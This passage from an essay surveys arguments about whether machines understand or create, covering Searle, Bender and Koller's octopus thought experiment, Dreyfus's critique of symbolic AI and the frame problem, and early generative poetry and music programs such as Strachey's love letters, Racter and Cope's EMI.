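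With this addition, Searle's view resembles Jefferson's view of sonnets, but applies to every sentence. On this view, however well a machine talks, it doesn't understand unless it is the kind of thing that can be conscious. David Chalmers had already observed in 1996 that consciousness was the real issue in Searle's later writings. No program of that time could keep up an open conversation, so Searle wasn't changing his standard because a machine had just met it.

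Searle's view has the awkward consequence that a zombie that talked exactly as people do would not understand a word, and nobody could ever find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that evolution could not have favored real understanding over a perfect imitation, since mates and predators respond only to behavior. Searle could answer that evolution uses whatever mechanism it finds, and that in animals this mechanism happened to be conscious. That would explain why people are conscious, but it would also mean that other mechanisms could produce the same behavior, as he had assumed in the case of the room.

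### An argument that made a prediction

Forty years after Searle's argument, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU stands for natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text could not keep giving convincing answers. They noted that Searle assumes perfect answers, but thought a text-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it could not connect its words to the world.

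Bender and Koller defined form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They wrote this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A language model's training data contains many examples of e and none of i, so they concluded that the model can't learn to do this from text alone, however much there is.

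In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk without being found out. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies with a phrase that B often used, "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller said the octopus would fail the Turing test at this point.

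This has the form of a production claim, with a grasp of meaning in place of felt experience. To test a real system, Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist begins to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over your head until your heart stops. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" several times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

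The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites work from 2023 in which researchers taught small networks of the kind used in language models to add. Present-day chatbots also give A sensible advice about the bear, telling her not to run, to look as large as possible and to keep the sticks between herself and the animal. They will suggest improvements to a coconut catapult, or to a gadget the user has just made up. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title.

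Bender and Koller have a partial defense. Chatbots are not pure language models, because engineers train them further on human judgments and often on images, and Bender and Koller allowed in their 2020 paper that such additions could teach a system some meaning. They also granted that public computer code contains a little of what a system needs to learn meaning, since programmers include tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. So a chatbot's good advice about bears doesn't strictly contradict their claim about training on text alone. The defense is weaker for arithmetic, because their claim there covered any pure language model.

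Bender and Koller seem to have been mistaken about the alternative to meaning. They reasoned that, because people are always finding new things to say, an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies, like the machine Ned Block imagined, which looks up everything it says in a table. Descartes made a similar assumption when he supposed that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every task. Guerzhoy suggests that the octopus could instead look for the simplest theory that fits its observations, as astronomers did to work out how the planets move without being able to touch them. It might notice that some words come and go with the tides, guess what those words are about, and build up a theory of life on the islands from there. Guerzhoy concedes that it would learn more slowly than someone who could run experiments.

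If a text-trained system helps A, then, as with the sonnet, either it understands something or helping her doesn't require understanding. Bender and Koller considered the same choice for translation. They said that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages ever translated as well as systems trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about bears and catapults. That would keep the claim about meaning but give up the claim about behavior, leaving an attribution claim like Searle's.

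The claim that language models don't know what words mean has lost some of its support. Bender and Koller explained GPT-2's useless advice by saying that it didn't know what the words meant. If that advice was evidence for the claim, useful advice from later models should be at least some evidence against it.

### Whether language models mean anything

In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine bits of language fluently without understanding them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the parrot argument works only if words get their meaning from links to things outside language, a view called externalism. On an internalist theory, meaning comes from relations among a system's own states. For example, a state might stand for kiwis because of how it connects to the states for "bird" and "flightless".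 Training on text could plausibly produce many such relations.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the internalist defense. It accepts that language models are sensitive to relations of meaning, but holds that these are patterns in how people talk about the world, not in the world itself. When a model prints "Paris is the capital of France", the human reader connects the sentence to the city. A critic could object that many people know Paris only from what others have said and still refer to it. The sceptic's best answer is that those people have at least seen some other city, whereas a model trained only on text has never seen anything. That answer is weaker against models that also train on images, although Searle would say, as he did about the robot's camera, that an image only gives a computer more symbols.

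Some researchers have looked inside the models for evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the internal states of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, encode where places are and when events happened in a simple, regular way. This is roughly what one would expect if a learner like Guerzhoy's octopus had worked out a map from text. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cautions that a match between internal states and the world doesn't prove that the model represents the world, because two models can have similar internal patterns without being sensitive to the same thing. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) instead uses tasks based on invented languages to argue that models use meaning to form abstractions.

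Another common objection is that predicting the next word is too simple a goal to produce anything like thought. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) answers that training for a simple goal can lead a network to pursue other goals that help with the first, and cites evidence that this happens. It still sees good reasons for scepticism, and its conclusion depends on the definition of understanding. If understanding means having adequate internal models of the world, for instance, a system without them doesn't understand, however well it performs.

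Sambrotta (2025), whose view *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses, argues that language models follow statistical patterns rather than norms of inference, so they can appear to reason without really giving reasons. No simple test of output could decide whether they really give reasons. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), O'Connor similarly thinks behavioral evidence alone cannot show whether language models take part in language games, Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities that give words their use. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) agrees that fluency doesn't settle whether a model's words refer to anything, but holds that if they do, they do so through the relations among words that the model has learned. Philosophers still disagree widely on these questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticizes arguments against mentality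 in language models, came out within a few months of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025).

Most of this work concerns reference, inference and internal structure, and a model could have all of these without feeling anything. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) addresses experience directly and gives models' imitation of human reports as a reason not to take their accounts of their inner lives at face value. The same doubt applies to what chatbots say about their own understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT said in 2024 that it understood English words, but a few questions later agreed that Searle's argument applied to it. Its training text probably included many statements by people that they understand English and many explanations of Searle's argument by philosophers.

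## Dreyfus's critique of symbolic AI: what he got right and wrong

Hubert Dreyfus, later Searle's colleague at Berkeley, expected computers to give poor answers, whereas Searle allowed that a computer might give perfect answers and denied only that it would understand them. In the early 1960s Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant through this connection, to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He concluded that Newell and Simon had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem, but that they were on the wrong track in trying to simulate human intelligence.

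*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) expanded the argument to book length, and *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) added a long introduction about what had happened since. Dreyfus named particular tasks and kinds of machine, which makes many of his claims checkable.

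### Simon and Newell's forecasts

Dreyfus began with a speech that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which was published as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that machines already existed "that think, that learn and that create". He forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that one would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also forecast that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

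None of these predictions had come true by November 1967. A computer beat the reigning chess champion in 1997, thirty years late. A program settled an open question in algebra in 1996, but machine proofs of important theorems came only in the 2020s. By the 1990s programs were composing music that many listeners admired. The forecast about psychology still looks wrong, because psychologists often use computer models but mostly don't state their theories as programs. In 2020 Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* concluded, reasonably at the time, that the world was still some distance from the future Simon and Newell had described, but that view would be much harder to defend now.

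In 1965, Dreyfus suggested that AI researchers meet on the tenth anniversary of the speech to compare their vision with reality. He reported in 1972 that nobody had. He was right to doubt the forecast dates, as was a chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, who remembered laughing at the chess forecast because he knew too much about chess. But Dreyfus also thought he knew why the programs were bad, and that faster computers would not fix the problem.

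### Three abilities that he thought programs lacked

Dreyfus called the first ability fringe consciousness, and his main example was a chess player thinking aloud for an experiment. The player says he notices that his opponent's rook is undefended. He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can check with his queen and capture the rook. Dreyfus called this second stage "counting out", and agreed that programs could do it. He wanted to know how the player noticed the rook. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had estimated that people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so the player couldn't have checked everything.

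Perhaps the player had searched very fast without being aware of it. Dreyfus replied that if the unconscious search was good, it was odd for the player to stop it halfway and continue slowly and consciously, and if it was bad, there was no point in repeating it consciously. He concluded that the player was dimly aware of cues from all over the board, which made one part of it look promising. William James had written about the "fringes of consciousness", where we hear a clock that we notice only when it stops. Dreyfus took from Polanyi the idea that this background awareness changes how things look. For example, the front of a familiar house looks like more than a facade because we are marginally aware of the rooms behind it.

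The argument about unconscious search is weaker than it looks, because it can make sense to follow a quick, rough process with a slow, exact one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and then a search to examine them. Dreyfus was right that good play has these two parts, but AlphaGo did both on digital computers.

The second ability Dreyfus discussed was telling the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program solved logic puzzles by turning one expression into another, using twelve permitted operations. To help it plan, they classed eight as essential, because these made large changes, and four as inessential. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had done this sorting themselves before the program started, and he thought it was the part that took insight. He argued that a program that did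 its own sorting would require another program to decide what mattered, and so on without end. People avoid this regress, he said, because they have needs. They often start with a vague sense that something is unsatisfactory, and find out what they wanted only when something relieves it.

The third was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and both would understand. Dreyfus also borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher on machine translation, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. "The box was in the pen." Readers see at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, since people know an endless number of such facts. Dreyfus added that the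 meaning of each word depends on the other words, which are ambiguous too. People settle each meaning only as far as the situation requires, but Dreyfus thought a digital computer would have to settle the meanings of all the words before it could settle the meaning of any one of them.

From these abilities he predicted what computers could and couldn't do. He thought they could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as checkers. Chess, Go and harder mathematics were "amenable to only a small extent", and ordinary language, riddles, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns were "totally intractable". He argued that significant progress on these harder tasks would require computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. Ordinary digital computers now do all of them, so this forecast was wrong.

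### The assumption that skill consists of rules

Simon and Newell were optimistic partly because they thought people must be following rules too, even when unaware of it. If so, researchers only had to find the rules. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus traced this optimism to four assumptions. The biological assumption was that the brain works with on-off signals, much as a digital computer does. The psychological one was that the mind applies rules to pieces of information. The epistemological one was that rules can capture whatever people know how to do, whether or not people follow them. The ontological one was that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense on its own.

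Dreyfus's best argument against the psychological assumption was already in the 1965 report. He imagined a chemical solution settling into equilibrium. A digital computer can solve the equations that describe this process, but the chemicals aren't solving equations. Likewise, the fact that rules describe a skill doesn't show that a skilled person follows them. In 1992 Dreyfus used this argument against the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who had argued that people still unconsciously follow the rules by which they learned to tie their shoelaces. By that reasoning, Dreyfus said, anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. In his brother Stuart's earlier account of how skill develops, a beginner at chess follows rules about controlling the center and counting pieces, a more experienced player sees weaknesses in a position, and a grandmaster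 usually just sees the move.

The example of the solution also supports the other side, because if equations describe the brain, a digital computer could in principle solve them and do whatever the brain does. Dreyfus accepted this but thought it hopeless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and even the simplest would take far too long to solve. He was left with two ways to get human abilities from a digital computer, writing down the rules or simulating the brain's chemistry. Language models are networks that learn from examples, which is neither of these. Frank Rosenblatt had been working on simple networks of this kind since the late 1950s, but Dreyfus gave the possibility little attention in his 1965 report.

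### How much depends on felt experience

Dreyfus's case rests mostly on having a body, on practical skill and on being involved in a situation, rather than on consciousness. In the 1965 report he put aside whether robots could fall in love and whether we would call them conscious if they did, and asked about simple things that children and some animals can do. In his preface to the 1972 book, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger observed that Dreyfus saw digital computers as limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body".

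Still, some of what Dreyfus described is felt. Fringe consciousness is a kind of awareness, and so is the vague dissatisfaction that gets a person started on a problem. In 1992 he wrote that needs, desires and emotions give people a direct sense of whether they are behaving appropriately. He can therefore answer Rosenthal's question about what conscious states do that nonconscious ones do not. Conscious states make the relevant things stand out, so people don't have to search for them. Jefferson's sonnet argument and Searle's Chinese room argument give experience no such function.

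But Dreyfus also called his three abilities forms of "information processing", and he never showed that only a felt process could produce them. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert made a similar complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He quoted Dreyfus asking how a determinate process could give rise to "experienced indeterminacy", and replied that one could just as well ask how small events in neurons give rise to an experience of largeness. Papert thought the question might interest a neurologist but was irrelevant to an engineer, because how chess feels to a person doesn't limit how a machine can play it. So Dreyfus made something close to a production claim, but he held that the abilities require a body and human needs, which would mean they require felt experience only if the needs have to be felt.

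### The Mac Hack game

In the 1965 report Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that the world championship was only two years away. He described how a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which beat him easily. SIGART, an AI newsletter, printed the game. According to Papert, its only comment was Dreyfus's own phrase, "no chess program can play even amateur chess", without the word "Still". Dreyfus complained of being misquoted, saying he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

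He was right about that sentence, which is in the present tense, and he didn't write in the report that a computer would never play chess or never beat him. But he did make predictions there. He wrote that "the boundary is near", and that because programs have to ignore some lines of play, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He admitted that for a finite game like chess this was only a practical objection. It was wrong as a practical forecast, because no human player has been able to compete with the best programs for about two decades.

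Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as one of the "significant developments" that Dreyfus had ruled out for digital computers. If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the limits of computers was unreliable. If it didn't count because it wasn't a champion, then Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded for aiming at ordinary competence. Dreyfus replied in 1972, describing himself as "a rank amateur" and saying that Mac Hack had won a few tournament games and then stopped improving, which he thought was what one should expect from a digital computer. But chess programs kept improving for the rest of the century.

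Papert also found plain mistakes. Dreyfus had accused Simon of exaggerating in a 1962 article about a "program" for finding winning combinations in chess, but the article was explicitly about people following a set of rules. Papert's most important criticism was that Dreyfus judged all possible digital machines by those of the 1950s, which had tiny capacity, using a theory that had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Much of the later improvement in computer chess did come from faster machines. Language also needed far more computing power, but hand-written rules were never enough, and it took programs that learned from examples.

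### Common sense and the frame problem

Dreyfus did much better on common sense. By about 1970, symbolic programs were impressive in tiny artificial worlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for example, could follow typed English instructions to move simulated blocks. But when researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories, they found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Dreyfus quotes the MIT researcher Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1982 Minsky called it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

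One part of the difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot reasons with statements in logic. After it paints a block red, it needs a rule to conclude that the block is now red. It also needs rules to conclude that painting the block did not move it, make it heavier or open the door. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts that might change, this could take nearly 100,000 statements about what each action leaves unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

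Philosophers were more interested in how a system could tell which consequences mattered. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot proves that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls.

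Dreyfus had given a similar example in 1965, about betting on horses. The horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have had a fight with the owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never place a bet, and one that checked only a fixed list would sometimes miss the fact that mattered. Papert replied that people miss such facts too, and that Dreyfus was comparing the machine with a superhuman gambler. This is true, but it doesn't explain how people manage as well as they do. A gambler who hears about the fight sees that it matters, even if it was never on his list.

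The largest attempt to solve the problem with rules was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to write down what everybody knows. One of its facts was that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is also in Washington. Lenat gave the project a 60% chance of success, but Dreyfus predicted that it would fail. He argued that a computer with more facts takes longer to find the relevant one, whereas a person who knows more about a subject usually finds it faster. Lenat planned to add further facts about which facts to use, and Dreyfus expected this to make things worse. Cyc continued for decades and collected millions of facts and rules, but it never gave computers general common sense. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus also predicted the failure of the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year Japanese effort to build intelligent machines, which the government closed in 1992 after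 it had produced little.

This part of the critique held up. Dreyfus predicted that symbolic AI would stall at everyday understanding and explained why, and well-funded people who wanted to prove him wrong did not succeed. In 1992 he acknowledged that nobody had proved the approach impossible.

### Whether neural networks vindicate him

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 article by Dreyfus and his brother, described two opposed visions of what computers could be, both dating from the early 1950s. In one, a computer manipulates symbols that stand for the world, and in the other it models the brain. By 1988 neural networks were popular again, which pleased the brothers. The networks learned from examples, with no rules about the task, and this supported Dreyfus's view that a skill does not require a theory.

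He still didn't expect them to succeed. Dreyfus wrote in the same introduction that the approach was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail". He told a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day, and the network had learned to recognize shadows. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and Dreyfus thought a network would pick the ways that matter to people only if it shared human concerns. He thought it might even need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain.

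Dreyfus had more hope for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. One such program had reached the level of a good tournament backgammon player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But he objected that in ordinary life a programmer would need a rule for how satisfying each action was in each situation, and that people neither have nor need such a rule. Engineers have since avoided writing one for chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better and training another network to predict their choices.

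Dreyfus also criticized programs that his own work had influenced. The philosopher Martin Heidegger held that skilled people mostly respond directly to their situation, without consulting a mental picture of it. At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote game-playing programs based on this idea, and people called the approach Heideggerian AI. Dreyfus thought it was progress, but noted that the programmers had still decided beforehand which features of the game could be relevant. He had made the same complaint in 1965 about the logic program and its twelve operations.

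Language models support Dreyfus's account of why symbolic AI failed, but they count against his prediction about neural networks. They pick up on context and ignore what is irrelevant, more or less as he said skilled people do, and nobody wrote down rules for how to do it. But Dreyfus considered this type of machine in 1992, and judged substantial progress toward brain-inspired AI "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

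### Language without a body, and robots with one

The claim that common sense needs a body has held up less well. Lenat had collected sentences that are hard for computers, such as "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence is "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" means the window. Dreyfus thought we understand such sentences by imagining how we would feel and by drawing on our practical knowledge of how to get closer to something behind a barrier. Language models interpret all three versions correctly, and they interpret "pen" as a playpen when it holds a toy box.

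Lenat's side also had a human example, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but had learned a great deal from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved around in the world, and that these might have let her learn from the books. That was a fair answer about Madeleine, but it doesn't apply to a model trained on text, which has no body.

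Dreyfus's defenders can say that people with bodies and needs wrote the text, so the model gets its sense of what matters from them. This is probably true, and it helps explain why networks generalize in more human ways than Dreyfus expected. But defenders who say this give up his conclusion that the machine itself would have to share our concerns and enough of our structure. The sociologist Harry Collins had a version of the theory that fits language models better. He has long held that belonging to a community of speakers matters more than having a particular kind of body. In *Embedded or embodied?*, Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults in the book.

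People have recently started citing Dreyfus again, this time against language models. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* grants that quoting him can feel like "a serious and well-earned vindication", but compares the tone of the revival to a conspiracy theory and points readers to Papert's reply. The comparison is a little unkind, since Dreyfus did see what was wrong with symbolic AI. But his evidence was about hand-written rules, and critics can't simply reuse it against machines that learn.

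His admirers have a better case in robotics. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at checkers or intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve. Dreyfus had likewise said that people were wrong to start with the highest human abilities when computers could not yet do what children do.

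Robots have improved since then, and Dreyfus was wrong about at least one physical skill. In a 1967 article that Papert mocked, he argued that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Housework is harder. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen before, though not reliably. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household robot that October and planned to have human operators remotely guide it through chores it had not learned.

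This gap fits Dreyfus's view that everyday skill is harder than it looks, but a shortage of training data explains it more simply. The internet contains trillions of words and almost no record of what fingers feel when they pick up a wet glass, so robots have had much less to learn from. The gap also doesn't show that a body is what chatbots are missing, since the robots have bodies and are still much worse at clearing a table than a chatbot is at explaining how to do it.

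## Early poem and music programs, and Hofstadter's forecast about emotion

In 1949 Jefferson asked for a sonnet or a concerto composed out of felt emotion. About three years later, Christopher Strachey, a programmer who knew Turing, wrote a program that printed love letters on a computer at Jefferson's university. Most accounts date the program to 1952, though Poetry Foundation (2017) dates it to August 1953. One letter, reprinted in *Strachey love letter algorithm* (Willison, 2024), begins "You are my avid fellow feeling. My affection curiously clings to your passionate wish."

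After a two-word greeting, every letter had five sentences, and Strachey allowed only two patterns:

- You are my ADJECTIVE NOUN.
- My ADJECTIVE NOUN ADVERB VERB your ADJECTIVE NOUN.

The computer picked a pattern at random and filled each slot with a random word from the matching list. In the longer pattern, it also chose at random whether to leave out the adverb and the adjectives. For the second sentence above, it used the longer pattern, skipped the first adjective, and drew "affection", "curiously", "clings to", "passionate" and "wish". If the short pattern came up twice in a row, the program joined the two sentences with a colon and dropped the second "You are". This produced "You are my wistful sympathy: my tender liking" in the same letter. Every letter was signed M.U.C., for Manchester University Computer.

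According to Columbia University Libraries, the program used only about 70 words but could produce some three hundred billion different letters. The total is so large because the word choices multiply. With 20 adjectives and 20 nouns, the short pattern alone gives 400 sentences, and two of them in a row give 160,000 pairs. Even so, the letters are so similar that reading three gives a good idea of the rest.

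Strachey chose words from Roget's Thesaurus that would sound amorous in almost any combination, so he didn't need to pick out the best letters afterwards. He called the method "a rather simple trick", much as Jefferson had called the faking of feelings "an easy contrivance". Gaboury (2022) describes Turing and Strachey as asking the machine to perform sincerity, camp and even love as well as intelligence. "Perform" seems the right word, since nobody took the letters as a sign that the computer was in love.

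### Kafka's nouns, Racter and a test with 16 readers

In 1959 Theo Lutz, a student in Stuttgart, published what he called stochastic texts, which were made partly by chance. He gave a Zuse Z22 computer sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives from Kafka's novel *The Castle*. The program put a word or phrase such as "every", "no" or "not every" in front of a noun, added "is" and an adjective, and joined some of the resulting statements with "and", "or" or "therefore". In English, two of the statements read "Not every look is near" and "No village is late", which sound a little like Kafka, mainly because the nouns and adjectives come from his novel.

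Lutz also suggested giving the machine a table of probabilities for which adjectives go with which nouns, so that it would print only the likelier pairs. He would have had to fill in the table by hand. Language models learn something similar automatically, on a much larger scale and with far more context.

*The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984) was advertised as the first book ever written by a computer. Its author was supposedly Racter, a program by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter that could conjugate verbs, form plurals and keep reusing a randomly chosen person or thing, so that a passage seemed to stay on its subject. The best-known passage, which begins "More than iron, more than lead, more than gold I need electricity," reads like a confession by a machine. It is hard to know how much Racter contributed, because Chamberlain chose the passages for the book, and in 1993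 the programmer Jorn Barger argued that the version of Racter sold to the public could not have written them without elaborate templates prepared by a person.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's Cybernetic Poet read a selection of an author's poems, recorded which words tended to follow which and in what rhythms, and generated new verse with similar patterns. Kurzweil also tested it on readers, which was unusual at the time. Thirteen adults and three children read 28 stanzas and said whether a person or the computer had written each one. The adults were right 63% of the time and the children 48%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

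The test was small, and single stanzas probably favored the computer. A program that tracks only word sequences can seem to make sense for a few lines, and readers of modern poetry are used to odd jumps. The lack of a plan would show over several pages. Later researchers have run much larger blind studies with language models and whole poems.

### What a chosen sample can show

Suppose a program writes 2,000 haiku and its programmer publishes the four best. Readers may well admire them, but they cannot tell whether the other 1,996 were nearly as good or mostly gibberish. To judge how well the program writes, they would need to see a random sample or the full output.

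Poets throw away bad drafts too, but they choose which lines to keep, and that judgment is a large part of being able to write. Chamberlain did the choosing for Racter. Hutson (2003), in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*, argues that someone who turns out thousands of haiku or inventions without separating the good from the bad may not count as creative at all.

A hand-picked sample can still be strong evidence against the claim that no machine could ever produce a good poem, since one good poem refutes it. The critic then has to show that the poem was a fluke or that a person did the important work. This was easy to show for most of the early poetry programs, but harder for a program that composed music.

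### Hofstadter's two forecasts

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had written a text generator himself as a young man in the mid-1960s. As he recalled in Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), it took random paths through a network of grammatical rules and filled in the nouns and verbs at random. Some of the sentences were long and very funny. He wondered how he differed from the program, and decided that his words, unlike the program's, had meaning behind them.

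In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize, Hofstadter guessed at the answers to several questions about the future of AI. He thought a program would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon. Music is a language of emotions, he said, and no program would write anything beautiful "until programs have emotions as complex as ours". He thought that to compose as Chopin or Bach did, a program would have to make its own way through the world and feel every moment of it. Some people had suggested that a cheap mass-produced "music box" might soon turn out new pieces in their styles, which he called "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit".

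This is a production claim, and Hofstadter explicitly tied it to feeling. Unlike Jefferson, he thought machines might one day have feelings, because he believed minds arise from huge numbers of small physical processes. He also made an exception for "forgeries", shallow imitations of the syntax of earlier music, which he thought programs might produce.

Hofstadter also thought that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Davis quotes him in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* as saying that such programs "will not be exclusively chess programs" and might say they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

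Hofstadter's chess forecast was the first to fail. In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but won one of the games. It was already clear to Davis that Hofstadter had been wrong, because a program that could beat almost anyone was built on the narrowest possible principles and could not have answered "What is checkmate?" But Davis thought the match also showed that Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak.

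In May 1997 Deep Blue won a rematch against Kasparov by three and a half points to two and a half, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. Friedland's *Wittgenstein and the Aesthetic Robot's Handicap* reports that Kasparov said the computer seemed really to think. Davis had said in advance that his deeper point would still hold after such a defeat, because a reasoner who can abstract has abilities that a chess program lacks. That is true, but it no longer supports a claim about chess.

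Hofstadter had already dropped his claim about chess during the 1996 match. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. He didn't look for some other feature of chess that Deep Blue had missed.

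### How EMI recombined a composer's work

Music written by rule is older than computers. Hutson mentions a numbered wheel that Giovanni Andrea Bontempi described in 1660 for people who knew nothing about composing, and a 1787 game, credited to Mozart, in which players throw dice to choose ready-made bars for a minuet. In 1980 Kemal Ebcioglu of IBM designed a program that used 270 rules to harmonize chorale tunes in the style of Bach. This approach was weak because an expert had to write down every rule and then every exception.

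David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found a way to take the material from finished music instead. He was stuck on a commissioned opera. Cope (1999) says that he started Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, in 1981 as a program to compose in his own style, but found that he was too close to his music to define that style. He therefore made EMI imitate other composers as well. The program was working by 1987, and Cope finished the opera with its help.

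To get a new mazurka, the user picks several Chopin mazurkas with similar tempos and ranges. EMI cuts them into fragments and looks for ways to join these. If a fragment leads to a certain group of notes in one mazurka, EMI follows it with a fragment from elsewhere that begins with the same notes. The join sounds natural because Chopin himself followed the first fragment with those notes.

If EMI did only this, the music would wander. Cope therefore had the program label each fragment by its musical tension as a statement, preparation, extension, antecedent or consequent. An antecedent leads the listener to expect a consequent, so a piece that ended on an antecedent would sound unfinished. EMI labels groups of fragments the same way, and then groups of groups, so that phrases and whole sections also come in a sensible order. Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, compares this to a jigsaw puzzle,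 in which each piece has to fit its neighbors and also belong in that part of the picture.

EMI also looks for what Cope called signatures, runs of four to ten notes that recur, with small changes, in at least two of a composer's works. One of Mozart's is a rising scale followed by a downward leap that resolves by step. EMI puts variations on these signatures into the new piece, where people who know the composer's music recognize them.

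People still made many of the decisions. The user chose the source pieces, and Cope adjusted the pattern matcher's settings for different composers and decided which results to publish. But he didn't write the tunes, and nothing in the program represented sadness or longing.

### What trained musicians heard

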